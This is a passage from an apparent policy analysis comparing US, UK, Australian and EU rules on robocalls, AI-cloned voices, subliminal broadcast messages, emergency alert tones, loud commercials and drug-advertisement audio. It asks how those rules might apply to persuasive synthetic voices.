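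In September 2026 the FCC proposed a scorecard of how well each provider stops illegal calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). In the same month state attorneys general urged it to make phone companies vet the businesses they deal with. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Under a Senate bill, phone companies would have to post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls, and the money could be seized if they let scams through. The cost would be minor for a large carrier but might be significant for a small one.

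The father in the third test case would get little help from any of this. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a cloned-voice call like his isn't legally a robocall unless the swindler also uses an autodialler. That looks like a mistake, because the statute covers calls made with either an autodialler or an artificial voice, and the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices depends on the voice alone. The legal question hardly matters in practice, because one call from an ordinary prepaid phone will not set off a spam filter, and the money will be gone by the time anyone traces the call.

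### The New Hampshire calls

The FCC had a far easier target in the case that prompted its ruling on AI voices. Calls using a clone of Biden's voice reached thousands of New Hampshire voters two days before the January 2024 primary and suggested that they save their votes for the general election. The caller ID displayed a number linked to a well-known political operative in the state who had nothing to do with the calls. Investigators traced the calls within about two weeks. Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, was behind them and said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

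The FCC proposed a $6 million fine in May 2024 and imposed it in September. It noted that Kramer had no consent for the calls, which breached the voice rule, but it based the fine on the Truth in Caller ID Act. That law forbids sending false caller ID to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The fine therefore depended on Kramer's intent and his use of someone else's phone number. If he had displayed his own number, the FCC would have had to base the fine on the voice rule. By December 2024 he had not paid, and the FCC referred the case to the Department of Justice.

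The FCC also proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo Telecom, the phone company that had put the calls on the network, for breaking the authentication rules. Lingo had given the calls the top grade under STIR/SHAKEN, the system meant to expose false numbers, even though their number was false. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. None of these arguments would have mattered under the voice rule, because they were about what the message meant or what kind of vote it concerned.

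The League of Women Voters and several voters did use the voice rule in a civil suit, along with the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that Kramer faced civil damages as well as fines.

The voice rule played a larger part in an earlier election case. In 2020, tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas received recorded calls falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined the two men responsible, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, about $5.1 million, or $4,500 for each of 1,141 calls made to mobile phones without consent. It did not have to prove that the warning was false or that it kept anyone from voting. The fine would also have been lawful if the recording had given correct polling hours.

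| Action | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FCC fine, Wohl and Burkman (2023) | Voice rule | $5.1 million, referred unpaid to the Department of Justice |
| FCC fine, Kramer (2024) | False caller ID | $6 million, referred unpaid to the Department of Justice |
| FCC settlement, Lingo (2024) | Caller ID authentication | $1 million, agreed by the company |
| State prosecution, Kramer (2025) | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal |
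| Civil suit, Kramer | Voting Rights Act and voice rule | Civil damages |

The FCC had an easier case under the voice rule than prosecutors had under the state's election law, but the rule alone did not make anyone pay. Lingo agreed to pay because it needed the FCC's permission to stay in business. Kramer and the two hoaxers did not pay, even though they were known by name and lived in the United States.

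### Britain's record

Britain has a similar rule with a much lower penalty per call. Its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations of 2003 forbid automated marketing calls without consent. They define an automated calling system as one that can dial a series of numbers and transmit "sounds which are not live speech". The test is close to the FCC's, but the rule covers only marketing calls from systems that can dial a series of numbers, so it would not apply to the call to the father.

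The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, enforces the regulations. In 2017 it fined Keurboom Communications £400,000, then a record for nuisance calls, for making almost 100 million automated calls. The fine came to less than half a penny per call, and the company was already in liquidation. Enough companies avoided fines through liquidation that the government changed the law in 2018 to let the regulator fine directors personally, up to £500,000. Legislation passed in 2025 raises the maximum fine for companies from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

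In 2025 the regulator fined two linked energy-marketing firms a total of £550,000 for calls that played clips recorded by voice actors, so that people thought they were talking to a live agent. American regulators spent years on the same technique in the soundboard dispute. In the British case, the phrase "not live speech" settled the question, since a recorded clip isn't live speech even when a person chooses which one to play. A sentence that an AI system composes and speaks during the call presumably isn't live speech either, although a company could argue about what "live" means.

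### A request to lift the rule for politics

The Club for Growth asked the FCC for permission rather than ignoring the voice rule as Kramer did, which is some evidence that the rule restrains identifiable, well-funded callers. If granted, its petition of 31 August 2026 would lift the consent requirement for any caller making a noncommercial political call to a mobile. Each caller could make no more than three calls to a line in any 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The Dispute Index notes that these conditions already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to landlines. The person called could not be charged for the call.

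The group says AI callers would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. It also wants the same treatment the FCC gives recorded calls about deliveries, bank accounts and medical appointments. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that the Constitution protects talking to a voter "at least as highly as a delivery update" (*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, ABC News, 2026).

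The comparison between political calls and delivery updates is weaker than it sounds. Someone who gets a delivery update has ordered a parcel and probably wants to know where it is, but a voter has done nothing to invite a political call. There is also no obvious limit on the number of groups that might call. Rouzer, for the National Consumer Law Center, argues that the cap is meaningless because so many campaigns and committees could call. Ten groups that each kept to the cap could call the same person 30 times in a month. The petition would also allow a group to keep calling for up to ten days after being asked to stop, which covers much of the end of a campaign.

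Swenson also quotes Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, who warned that AI-led conversations could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate voters with incomplete information. Some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the change could weaken a major deterrent. The New Hampshire case supports his view, because laws against deception would have remained available there too, but the jury acquitted.

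EPIC told the FCC that there is no workable definition of a political call. The rule for mobiles does not currently require one, because a recorded call without consent is illegal whether it is political or commercial. Exempting political calls would make legality depend on the subject of the call, which would also make the rule harder to defend constitutionally.

The FCC's notice inviting comments on the petition also covered an unrelated request from Joe Shields. He wants the agency to treat a texting system as an autodialler if its human operator only clicks "send" on thousands of messages an hour. The petition would excuse callers who admit to using a machine, while Shields's request would apply the rule to callers who disguise their use of one with a token human operator.

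The reply period closed on 19 October. EPIC was still urging the FCC to refuse the petition on 30 October, and the FCC granted no exemption before the midterm elections on 3 November. That outcome depended on timing and the agency's choice. The petition can remain pending after the election it was written for, and a later commission could grant it.

### Who has to answer for the voice

Someone enforcing a rule on delivery doesn't have to prove that a message was false or that it hurt anyone, but she still has to find the caller, bring him before a court with jurisdiction over him and find assets to collect. For the insurance call, how hard that is depends on who is behind it. A licensed insurer has a regulator and a reputation, and $500 per call is a serious threat to it. A marketing agency that dissolves a few months after it is set up has neither, so a sensible rule would also hold the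 insurer that hired it responsible.

Regulators can reach the maker of the companion app more easily than most robocallers, because it has its name on the app, customers who pay monthly and a place in an app store that it wants to keep. The same is true of the company whose voice assistant hurries over the word "Decline". The poor enforcement record against foreign phone gangs is therefore weak evidence that a rule on delivery would fail against companies like these. Fines that arrive years late would also matter less, because the companies would still be there to pay them.

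Small developers are the exception, because they can build a companion app on a rented speech model, run it from abroad and abandon it after a regulator's first letter. For these cases, the telephone record suggests looking for a business that can refuse them service, as Lingo could have refused the fake Biden calls. That might be the app store or the speech provider. The speech provider may know very little about how its customers use the voice. Lingo also carried the calls without checking who was entitled to the number, but regulators could hold it to account because a rule already required it to check.

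## Bans on subliminal techniques in broadcasting

The telephone rules depend on whether a person or a machine produces the voice. Several countries also have broadcasting rules that depend on whether the audience can perceive a message at all. These are a natural model to consider because one worry about expressive AI speech (computer-generated speech whose prosody conveys emotion or attitude) is that it may sway people without their noticing.

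### Hidden messages and unnoticed influence

A subliminal technique tries to influence an audience with a stimulus too brief, faint or quiet for them to consciously perceive. Psychologists define the threshold of perception in two ways. By the subjective measure, a stimulus is below the threshold if people report seeing or hearing nothing. By the objective measure, it is below the threshold only if people do no better than chance when guessing what it was. The objective measure is stricter because people who honestly report perceiving nothing may still guess better than chance. Both thresholds vary from person to person and with the lighting and noise in the room.

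People can also claim to have perceived a subliminal message that they cannot correctly identify. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note (Schiller, 1982–83), describes a 1956 BBC broadcast that included a four-word subliminal news item and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 people who replied, 150 claimed to have perceived the message and only 20 got it right.

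People can notice a message without noticing how it influences them. If an insurer plays gentle piano music behind its advertisement, viewers hear the piano but may not realize that it made them trust the insurer more. Writers often call this influence subliminal too. In a 1968 ruling on cigarette advertising, Judge David Bazelon worried about the "subliminal impact" of jingles that people heard without listening to them. But anyone could hear the jingles, so they were not subliminal in the sense that the broadcasting bans mostly use. This distinction largely determines how the bans apply to a synthetic voice.

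### Vicary's cinema and the trials that followed

James Vicary, an American market researcher, made subliminal advertising famous in 1957, when he announced that his company had flashed messages telling people to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola during films at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. The flashes lasted one three-thousandth of a second and came every five seconds. Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), a trade magazine, reported that popcorn sales had risen 57.5%. Coca-Cola sales supposedly rose 18%.

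Within months, 41% of Americans in one survey had heard of subliminal advertising. Vicary never published the study, although advertisers and psychologists pressed him to. In 1962 he told the magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful.

By then several broadcasters had tried the technique. WTWO, a television station in Bangor, Maine, added the words "Write W-TWO" to one frame in a loop of 250, so they appeared about every 11 seconds. The station ran the message on alternate days and counted its mail. Its president, Murray Carpenter, could not see the words, though his engineer thought he sometimes could. Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* quoted Carpenter as saying that after two months there was "no 'feel' yet" for whether it worked. In 1958 two Indiana University academics superimposed a faint "Watch Frank Edwards"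 on a local station's nightly film, and their published analysis found no persuasive effect.

Two radio stations did something closer to what a synthetic voice could do now. WCCO in Minneapolis inserted "phantom spots" of up to five syllables, such as "Hear Ike tonight", into music and into pauses between lines of dialogue. KLTI in Longview, Texas, sold the idea to local shops and played their slogans over instrumental music. These spots were quiet and easy to miss, but people could hear them. One of WCCO's test listeners said he understood a spot only when the music ended, well after the spot had played. A rule against only those messages that people cannot perceive would therefore not have covered the spots, even though the stations designed them to escape listeners' attention.

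The industry acted before the government did. In 1958 the broadcasters' trade association added a ban on subliminal messages to its radio and television codes, but had no way to enforce it. Two bills to prohibit the messages died in committee in the House of Representatives. In 1957 the FCC had responded to a congressman's request for a moratorium by suggesting that stations proceed with caution. In 1971 it still allowed subliminal messages in entertainment programmes, because it held that the law requiring sponsors to identify themselves applied only to commercials.

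### What the rules forbid

The FCC changed its position after a television advertisement for a game called Husker-Du flashed the words "Get it" at viewers before Christmas 1973. The company behind the advertisement withdrew it and blamed a young man at the production house. In a public notice on 24 January 1974, the FCC said that broadcasters who used subliminal techniques were acting against the public interest. It added that such broadcasts, "whether effective or not," "clearly are intended to be deceptive."

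Under this reasoning, the FCC does not have to prove that a hidden message changed anyone's behaviour, and Vicary's data would not have helped it do so. The reasoning also makes the ban a form-based rule, which applies whatever the message says. Schiller mentions a Los Angeles station that flashed "Drive safely" during the news to reduce accidents, which would be as improper under the 1974 notice as "Get it".

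The notice is a policy statement that the FCC has never turned into a detailed regulation, so it has less legal force than it may seem to. The entry on subliminal perception in the federal rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Subliminal perception*, only cites the 1974 notice and a 1977 bulletin that repeated it. The FCC's 2019 manual for the public describes subliminal programming as "designed to be perceived on a subconscious level only". Under that wording, the policy doesn't cover a message that people can also perceive consciously, however subtle it is.

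British rules use broader language. An older code for television advertisements banned any technical device that used "images of very brief duration" or other means to influence viewers "without their being aware or fully aware" of what had been done. The Communications Act 2003 applies similar wording to television and radio programmes, and the current advertising code for broadcasters has its own version. The test in these rules is whether people know what someone is doing to them, which is not quite the same as whether they can perceive the message. Read literally, this wording could cover the insurer's piano.

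Australia's rule comes from an industry code that the regulator enforces. In the version in force in 2007, clause 1.8.4 prohibited programmes that attempted to convey information by sending messages "below or near the threshold of normal awareness", according to Crikey's *Back to the 50s* (2008). Without the word "near", a broadcaster could defend a flashed message by finding one viewer who had seen it, since thresholds vary from person to person.

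The European Union bans subliminal techniques only in commercial messages. Article 9 of its Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which governs television and video on demand, prohibits them without defining the term. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) summarises the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which also uses the word "subliminal". The guidelines describe such techniques as stimuli too brief or subtle to notice, delivered through sound, images or touch. The directive does not cover radio, the most obvious medium for a hidden voice, so any ban there depends on national law.

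### The enforcement record

In September 1981 Schiller telephoned the FCC to ask about its record. A compliance officer told him that questions came up periodically, "but no one has been caught doing it yet". The FTC referred him to the FCC's policy statement. An FTC attorney said the agency could act under its general powers against deceptive advertising, but only if it could prove that an advertiser had used the technique deliberately and that it had a significant effect on commerce. The FTC's policy was to welcome complaints from rival advertisers, but it had received none since 1974.

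The FCC's best-known case came during the 2000 presidential election. A Republican National Committee advertisement attacked Al Gore's prescription drug plan, saying it would leave decisions to "bureaucrats". For one thirtieth of a second, the letters "RATS" filled the screen in capitals larger than any other word in the advertisement, according to PBS NewsHour's *Bush Defends "Rats" Ad* (2000). The advertisement ran for two weeks before the Gore campaign drew attention to the word. Republicans said the flash was meant to make the advertisement more visually interesting. George W. Bush said in CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC* that "one frame out of 900" was hardly a conspiracy. That ratio proves little, because subliminal messages are brief by design.

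Democratic senators Ron Wyden and John Breaux asked the FCC to investigate. The FCC wrote to 217 television stations that might have shown the advertisement, asking how often they had run it and whether anyone there knew about the word, according to CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*. In the letter, the FCC reminded the stations of its 1974 policy but said it had not decided whether the advertisement violated that policy.

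The FCC had authority over the stations but not over whoever made the advertisement. A station that receives a finished commercial has little reason to examine it frame by frame. Asking whether anyone at a station knew about the subliminal technique was fair to the stations, but it made a breach harder to establish, because the people most likely to know did not work for them. The FCC's *Daily Digest* (2001) records that the Enforcement Bureau dismissed the senators' request in March 2001. No station was penalised, and Commissioner Gloria Tristani issued a separate statement on the dismissal.

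Australia's regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), did find a breach. On 28 October 2007 Network Ten broadcast the ARIA awards, the country's main music prizes, and flashed the logos of sponsors including KFC, Toyota and Telstra on screen as presenters introduced the nominees. Media Watch, a programme on the public broadcaster ABC, exposed the flashes, and several viewers complained. The regulator examined the recording at slow speed and frame by frame, according to ScreenHub's *ACMA*.

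Ten argued that the rapid cuts suited the show's fast-paced look. In October 2008 ACMA rejected that defence and found that the cuts were a technique for conveying information below or near the threshold of awareness. It did not fine the network. iTnews' *Channel Ten guilty of subliminal ads* (2008) reports that ACMA told Ten to pass the findings to its production staff, stop using such graphics and alert outside producers to the clause. ACMA considered this proportionate for the network's first such breach and warned the industry that it would treat another more severely.

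Media Watch then asked ACMA where the threshold lay. iTnews' *ACMA gives green light for more subliminal ads* reports that ACMA considered a two-frame flash near the threshold and therefore unlawful, but a three-frame flash "at or above" it and therefore allowed. Australian television showed 25 frames a second, so the line fell between 80 and 120 milliseconds. An editor can follow that rule by counting frames, but it allows advertisers to use flashes just one frame longer than an unlawful one, and it counts only flashes below the threshold as "near" it. Jonathan Holmes, who presented Media Watch, mocked the idea that something at the threshold isn't near it.

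British regulators do not seem to have fined anyone for a subliminal message, although a minor finding could have gone unnoticed in a routine bulletin. The documented record for the United States, Britain and Australia since 1974 contains one finding of breach and no fines.

### Whether hidden messages work

Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects than Vicary claimed. In 1996 the marketing researcher Charles Trappey pooled 23 studies of subliminal advertising and consumer choice and found an average correlation of about 0.06. With an effect of that size, if 47 in 100 people would choose a product without the hidden message, about 53 would with it. The real effect may be smaller, since researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find nothing.

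Hidden messages do seem to work under some conditions that the average doesn't show. In a study published in 2006, Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" at students who believed they were doing a visual task. Students who saw it were more likely to choose that drink afterwards, but only if they were thirsty. In one of the experiments, the researchers made some of them thirsty with a salty sweet. The flash pushed people towards one way of satisfying a desire they already had. However, the students made their choice in a laboratory within minutes of the flash, while a viewer at home usually has hours or days to forget the message.

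Subliminal sound has performed worse in tests than subliminal images. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested commercial tapes with hidden spoken messages meant to improve memory or self-esteem. They gave the tapes to 237 volunteers who wanted these improvements, after secretly swapping the labels on half of them. After a month of listening, neither kind of tape had produced its advertised effect, yet more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. Complaints and testimonials would therefore have been a poor guide for regulators, because they would have reflected the labels more than the recordings.

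All of this concerns stimuli that people do not perceive. It is weak evidence about a voice that a listener hears perfectly well.

### Why there are so few cases

The bans may have produced so few cases because they deterred broadcasters, or because there was never much to ban. The evidence on effects favours the second explanation. A technique that influences at most a few people in a hundred, under favourable conditions, isn't worth the risk of a scandal. Bush spent several days answering questions about the "RATS" advertisement, which was a heavier penalty than any the FCC imposed.

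But advertisers and shopkeepers also buy things that don't work. By the 1980s more than 80% of Americans knew the term "subliminal advertising", and about 70% of those believed that it increased sales. Outside broadcasting, where the FCC's notice did not apply, a company called Behavioral Engineering charged shops $4,800 a year for a device that mixed "I am honest. I will not steal" into their background music. The self-help tapes found buyers too. Broadcasters might well have sold subliminal messages, as KLTI had begun to do in 1957, if their industry code and the FCC's notice hadn't discouraged it. So the bans probably deterred attempts, even if those attempts would have accomplished very little.

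The small number of known cases could also mean that hidden messages were common and nobody looked, but this is much less plausible for the period since home recording let any viewer pause a broadcast. At a 1981 hearing on a proposed ban for alcohol advertisements, Charles Adams of the American Association of Advertising Agencies admitted that nobody reviewed commercials for subliminal content, explaining that the industry was confident there wasn't any. That reasoning was circular, and the claim would have been hard to check at the time. Outsiders, not regulators, later exposed both the "RATS" frame and the ARIA logos. Millions of people could do the same, so if flashing frames had been a widespread practice, many more cases should have come to light.

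Schiller points out that slow playback is less effective against a faint image laid over many frames, because it does not isolate the image. Hidden sound is easier to find because someone with a recording can amplify it or slow it down.

The scarcity of disputes over these bans is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a limit on expressive voices. When advertisers stopped hiding messages, they gave up a technique of doubtful value. If a sympathetic voice sells more insurance, a company has a reason to fight the rule, look for loopholes and pay lawyers to dispute the meaning of words such as "near".

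### A voice that people can hear

A rule limited to messages below the threshold of perception would not cover most of the pressure that an expressive voice can apply. The man who says goodnight to his companion app is affected because he hears that the voice sounds hurt. The woman with the flooded house hears the agent's sympathy. The father hears his daughter's voice clearly but is mistaken about who is using it. None of these voices conveys a message "on a subconscious level only", so the FCC's definition would not apply to them even if they were broadcast on the radio.

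The hurried "Decline" in the consent prompt is a harder case. Leschanowsky and colleagues' listeners still found the sentence natural enough, so people may not notice the difference in speed, though a listener could notice it and still think the sentence natural. Even if nobody noticed, both words would be fully audible. The Australian clause required a message below or near the threshold, and an unnoticed change in the pace of an audible word is hard to describe as a separate message.

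The British wording might work better because it could cover speech that people notice but whose purpose or effect they miss. A designer who makes a synthetic voice say "Decline" faster is arguably influencing people who are not fully aware of what has been done. The same goes for a company that makes its app sound hurt to keep a lonely customer talking, since he may hear the tone as part of the conversation and not realize that the company chose it to retain him.

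A ban on influencing people without their being "fully aware" of it would also cover a great deal of ordinary broadcasting. Few viewers are fully aware of how a film score frightens them, or that a newsreader lowers her voice to report a death. To avoid banning these techniques, a regulator would need a further test, such as whether a technique works only if people don't know about it. A synthetic voice that sounds hurt when a user says goodnight might not meet even that test, because someone who knows that a company designed the voice can still feel guilty about leaving it.

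Sound that people cannot consciously hear is much easier to regulate. A companion app could hide a whispered "stay with me" beneath its own speech or beneath music through masking, in which a louder sound hides a quieter one close to it in pitch and time. A ban on subliminal techniques would cover this well, and it would not obviously interfere with lawful uses of synthetic speech, since audiobooks and restored voices must be heard to be useful. Evidence from the self-help tapes suggests that the whisper would have no effect, but the FCC's 1974 reasoning would still apply, because hiding a message from people in order to influence them is deceptive whether or not it works.

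The rule would need careful drafting because audio has no equivalent of counting frames. Whether a whisper is audible depends on the music around it, the listener's hearing, and whether she is wearing headphones. A regulator could instead prohibit any speech in the output that is missing from the transcript shown to the user, which would avoid the need to measure a threshold. The radio stations' phantom spots would also break that rule, although they were faintly audible.

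The existing bans apply to broadcasters, so they do not cover a companion app or a telephone call. They would have to be extended, and would then be harder to enforce than they are in broadcasting. Every viewer of the ARIA awards received the same pictures, and anyone with a recording could check them. An app generates its words and tones for one person in one conversation, and usually only the company has the recording needed to check for a hidden whisper.

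## Rules that measure the sound itself

Some rules limit the sound itself, regardless of whether a machine is speaking or whether the audience notices a message. One American rule reserves certain tones for emergencies, another caps the loudness of television advertisements, and a third requires drug companies to speak about side effects as clearly as benefits. The rule on emergency tones is the most exact about sound, and the rule on drug advertisements is the least exact.

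### Emergency alert tones

American broadcasters carry official warnings about tornadoes, missing children and other dangers through the Emergency Alert System. Each warning opens with three harsh bursts of sound that carry data, followed by a two-tone signal to get people's attention and then a spoken message. Federal regulations require the bursts to switch rapidly between 1,562.5 and 2,083.3 hertz and the attention signal to combine tones of 853 and 960 hertz. Mobile phones play the same attention tones for wireless alerts.

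Section 11.45 of the FCC's rules forbids anyone to transmit the Emergency Alert System's tones and data bursts, or a recording or simulation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorised test or a public service announcement about the system. The FCC's *False, Fraudulent, or Unauthorized Use of the Emergency Alert System* (2019) explains that people who keep hearing the tones in advertisements and dramas may start to ignore them. The data bursts also activate alert equipment, so playing them can set off false alerts and lock out real ones. In 2014 a syndicated radio show broadcast a recording of an old national test and triggered alerts in several states. The show's owner, iHeartMedia, paid $1 million the next year.

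An imitation that equipment can't read won't trigger anything, but it can still teach people to ignore the real signal. Without a ban on imitations, a film producer could stay within the law by raising each tone a few hertz. The FCC counts a sound as a simulation if an average listener could reasonably mistake it for the real signal. Bells, klaxons and police sirens are exempt.

Whether listeners mistake a sound for an alert depends partly on context. In 1991 a St. Louis radio station played an ordinary "bleep" and announced, over the sound of civil defence sirens, that the United States was under nuclear attack. Listeners took the bleep for the emergency signal. The FCC had no specific ban yet, so it relied on a statute against false distress signals. Under today's test, an enforcer would struggle to judge such a bleep without considering the announcement, so even this rule is not purely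 about form.

Still, the FCC doesn't have to prove that anyone lied or was harmed. Its separate, content-focused rule against broadcast hoaxes applies only if a station knows its information about a crime or catastrophe is false, can foresee substantial public harm and causes it. In 2019 Discovery agreed to pay $68,000 over a documentary series that included a genuine phone alert recorded after Hurricane Harvey. The emergency was over by the time the programme aired.

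Many of the companies that have paid penalties are well known. In 2015 the FCC fined Viacom $1.12 million and ESPN $280,000 because their channels had run a trailer for the film *Olympus Has Fallen* that contained the tones. The FCC holds a channel responsible for material that someone else produced, and it can count each showing as a separate violation. ABC agreed to pay $395,000 in 2019 over a comedy sketch. In January 2025 the FCC proposed to fine ESPN again, over a basketball promotion.

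The FCC also pursues smaller lapses in the alert system, such as a broadcaster's failure to take part in nationwide tests (Winslow, 2026, *Corridor Television Pays $27,000 for Violations of FCC's EAS Rules*). But fines may become harder to impose. *FCC Pirate Radio Fines Face New Test After SCOTUS Ruling* (Radio Ink, 2026) reports that a Supreme Court decision limits what the FCC can do to unlicensed stations, and the same limits may apply to cases about alert tones.

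Fines do little against people the FCC cannot identify. Coats (2026) reports in *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio* that the FCC adopted its first mandatory security standards for the alert system after hackers hijacked a string of radio stations in 2025 and 2026. Those standards put the burden on the stations, much as the call authentication rules put it on phone companies.

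A ban on alert tones restricts speakers very little because the government invented the signal and nobody needs it for anything else. If the insurance agent in the first test case opened its call with the two tones, a regulator could object without listening to the rest. The regulator could not reserve an urgent tone of voice for emergencies in the same way, because an urgent human voice has many honest uses.

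### Loud commercials

For years, viewers complained that television commercials were louder than the programmes around them. In 2010 Congress passed the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act, which made an industry standard compulsory for television stations and for cable and satellite companies. Under FCC rules that took effect in December 2012, the average loudness of a commercial may not exceed that of the surrounding programming.

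A loudness meter filters the recording so that each frequency counts roughly as much as it does to the human ear, then squares the filtered signal and averages it over time. For a single audio channel, the loudness in LKFS is L = −0.691 + 10 log₁₀ z, where z is that average. A rise of 1 LKFS is the same as a rise of 1 decibel. American broadcasters generally aim for −24 LKFS.

The weak point is that loudness is averaged over the whole commercial. The FCC's *Updates to the Commission's Rules Implementing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports that some advertisers "game" the standard with a very loud opening followed by quieter sound. For example, a 30-second commercial that must average −24 can spend its first five seconds at −18, which is four times the permitted average power, if the other 25 seconds are at about −28. The opening startles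 viewers, but the commercial still complies. Since 2013 the calculation has left out completely silent passages, but very quiet ones still count and lower the average.

Complaints dropped sharply in the first years of the rules but later rose, from about 750 in 2022 to 825 in 2023 and at least 1,700 in 2024, counting only those that appear to concern broadcast, cable and satellite television. They are few compared with the millions of complaints about unwanted calls. They are also a poor measure of how many commercials break the rule, because viewers complain about what annoys them, and a commercial with a loud opening may be legal.

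The FCC does not appear to have fined anyone for a loud commercial, and the way it enforces the rules makes a fine unlikely. It contacts a station only after finding a "pattern or trend" of complaints, and it has declined to say how many complaints that takes. The station then has 30 days to check 24 hours of its own programming. Stations can also avoid liability by showing that they routinely use the right equipment or, for commercials that others insert, by relying on certificates and periodic tests.

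In February 2025 the FCC asked the public whether the standard should use something other than a simple average. It also asked whether it has any power over streaming services, which have drawn a growing number of complaints, but it proposed no rules for them. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks warned that applying the act to streaming would be a new reading of it, and that courts would no longer defer to the FCC's interpretation.

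California acted without the FCC, through a state law signed in October 2025. Since July 2026, the law has barred streaming services from playing advertisements to Californians more loudly than the programmes they accompany. Tom Umberg, the state senator behind it, said the bill was inspired by a colleague's baby being woken by streaming advertisements. Because the law refers to the federal standard, a commercial that opens with a five-second blast could presumably pass in California too.

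### Side effects in drug advertisements

In the United States, drug companies can advertise prescription drugs directly to the public. A television or radio advertisement that names a drug and the condition it treats must include a "major statement" of the drug's main side effects and of who should not take it. In 2007 Congress required companies to present this statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner" and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to set standards for judging whether they do. The FDA proposed standards in 2010. The final version, *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), governs only how the major statement is presented, not what it contains.

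The rule has five standards. The statement must use language that ordinary consumers understand. On television, its key phrases must also appear as text while the voice reads them, and that text must be easy to read. During the statement, the advertisement must not include sounds or images likely to interfere with comprehension. The fifth standard requires the spoken statement to be "at least as understandable" in volume, articulation and pacing as the audio in the rest of the advertisement.

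The 2010 draft had only required the audio to be understandable. The FDA made the standard comparative because companies already have a strong incentive to make the benefits of a drug easy to follow. Each advertisement's risk information is thus judged against its own presentation of benefits, and the FDA doesn't need to set a number of words per minute. One commenter, who complained about risks "raced through as if being uttered by an auctioneer", wanted the pace to be identical for risks and benefits, but the FDA did not require this. Risks may be read slightly faster if people can follow them just as well, so proving a breach requires a judgement about comprehension, which can't be made by timing the speech alone.

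The FDA was even less specific about neutrality. It knew of no earlier regulation that defined a "neutral manner" for disclosures and took the phrase to mean unbiased. Some commenters objected to voices that list risks in a monotone or a reassuring tone. The final rule has no separate test for tone because the FDA expects its five standards together to produce a neutral presentation. A narrator could describe liver failure in a soothing voice and still meet the standard for audio. The FDA might say that the soothing tone interfered with comprehension, but listeners can understand a warning and still feel less worried by it.

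The FDA's own experiment gives some reason for caution about such rules. It tested whether viewers understood the spoken risks less well when the images were cheerful or clashed with those risks, and found no support for either idea. Showing the risks as text while a voice read them did improve understanding. The FDA still kept its standard on interference, citing other research on distraction, but stressed that the standard does not ban upbeat music or pleasant scenes outright.

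Enforcement increased suddenly in September 2025. *Note to Pharma* (Levy, 2019) recounts that the FDA had objected to dancing during the risk statement in 2016 and again in 2019. The 2023 rule became binding in November 2024. According to *2025 FDA Advertising & Promotion Enforcement Letters*, a table by the law firm King & Spalding, none of the five letters that the FDA sent to drug companies between February and May 2025 concerned a television commercial. They dealt with material such as exhibition panels, web pages and an Instagram post. On 9 September, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the FDA to enforce its advertising rules, and the agency released more than 60 letters about advertisements for approved drugs the same day. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026) describes the pace in the following months as faster than the industry had seen for many years.

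King & Spalding's table lists about 30 television commercials from 2025 in which the FDA objected to the presentation of the major statement. The complaints concern rapid scene changes, eye-catching images, music and on-screen text. None concerns a voice that read the risks too quickly, too quietly or unclearly. The entries for the cancer drug Kisqali and the blood-disease drug Fabhalta mention high speed, but only for information about how well the drugs work. The entries are short summaries, so they may omit remarks about the voice that appear in the letters. Even so, the part of the rule closest to prosody seems to have played almost no role in the crackdown.

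Most companies may have been reading the risks at an acceptable pace. It is hard to tell from the letters, because nearly all the September letters about approved drugs cite no specific regulation, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* (2025). Companies have little chance of getting a court to clarify the standard. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* (2025) notes that courts do not treat such letters as final agency action. The same obstacle stopped the soundboard industry from challenging the FTC staff's letter.

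The FDA is now moving away from regulating delivery and toward regulating how much an advertisement says. It plans to require much fuller risk information in broadcast drug advertisements. Experts quoted in RAPS's *Experts* think this could amount to a ban because the advertisements would become so long and expensive. In one of its latest letters, the FDA objected that the gymnast Simone Biles had praised a skin drug on morning television without mentioning its risks.

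### Why only some of these rules lead to penalties

Exact measurement does not guarantee enforcement. The loudness rule relies on a meter and a published formula, but it has not produced many fines. The ban on alert tones has cost broadcasters millions of dollars, even though borderline cases depend on what an average listener might think.

A comparison with robocallers shows that enforcement is possible when speakers are licensed or well known. The FCC could collect from ABC because ABC is an established company whose stations need licences. But the stations that carry loud commercials are just as easy to find, so the ease of identifying speakers can't explain the difference between the two FCC rules.

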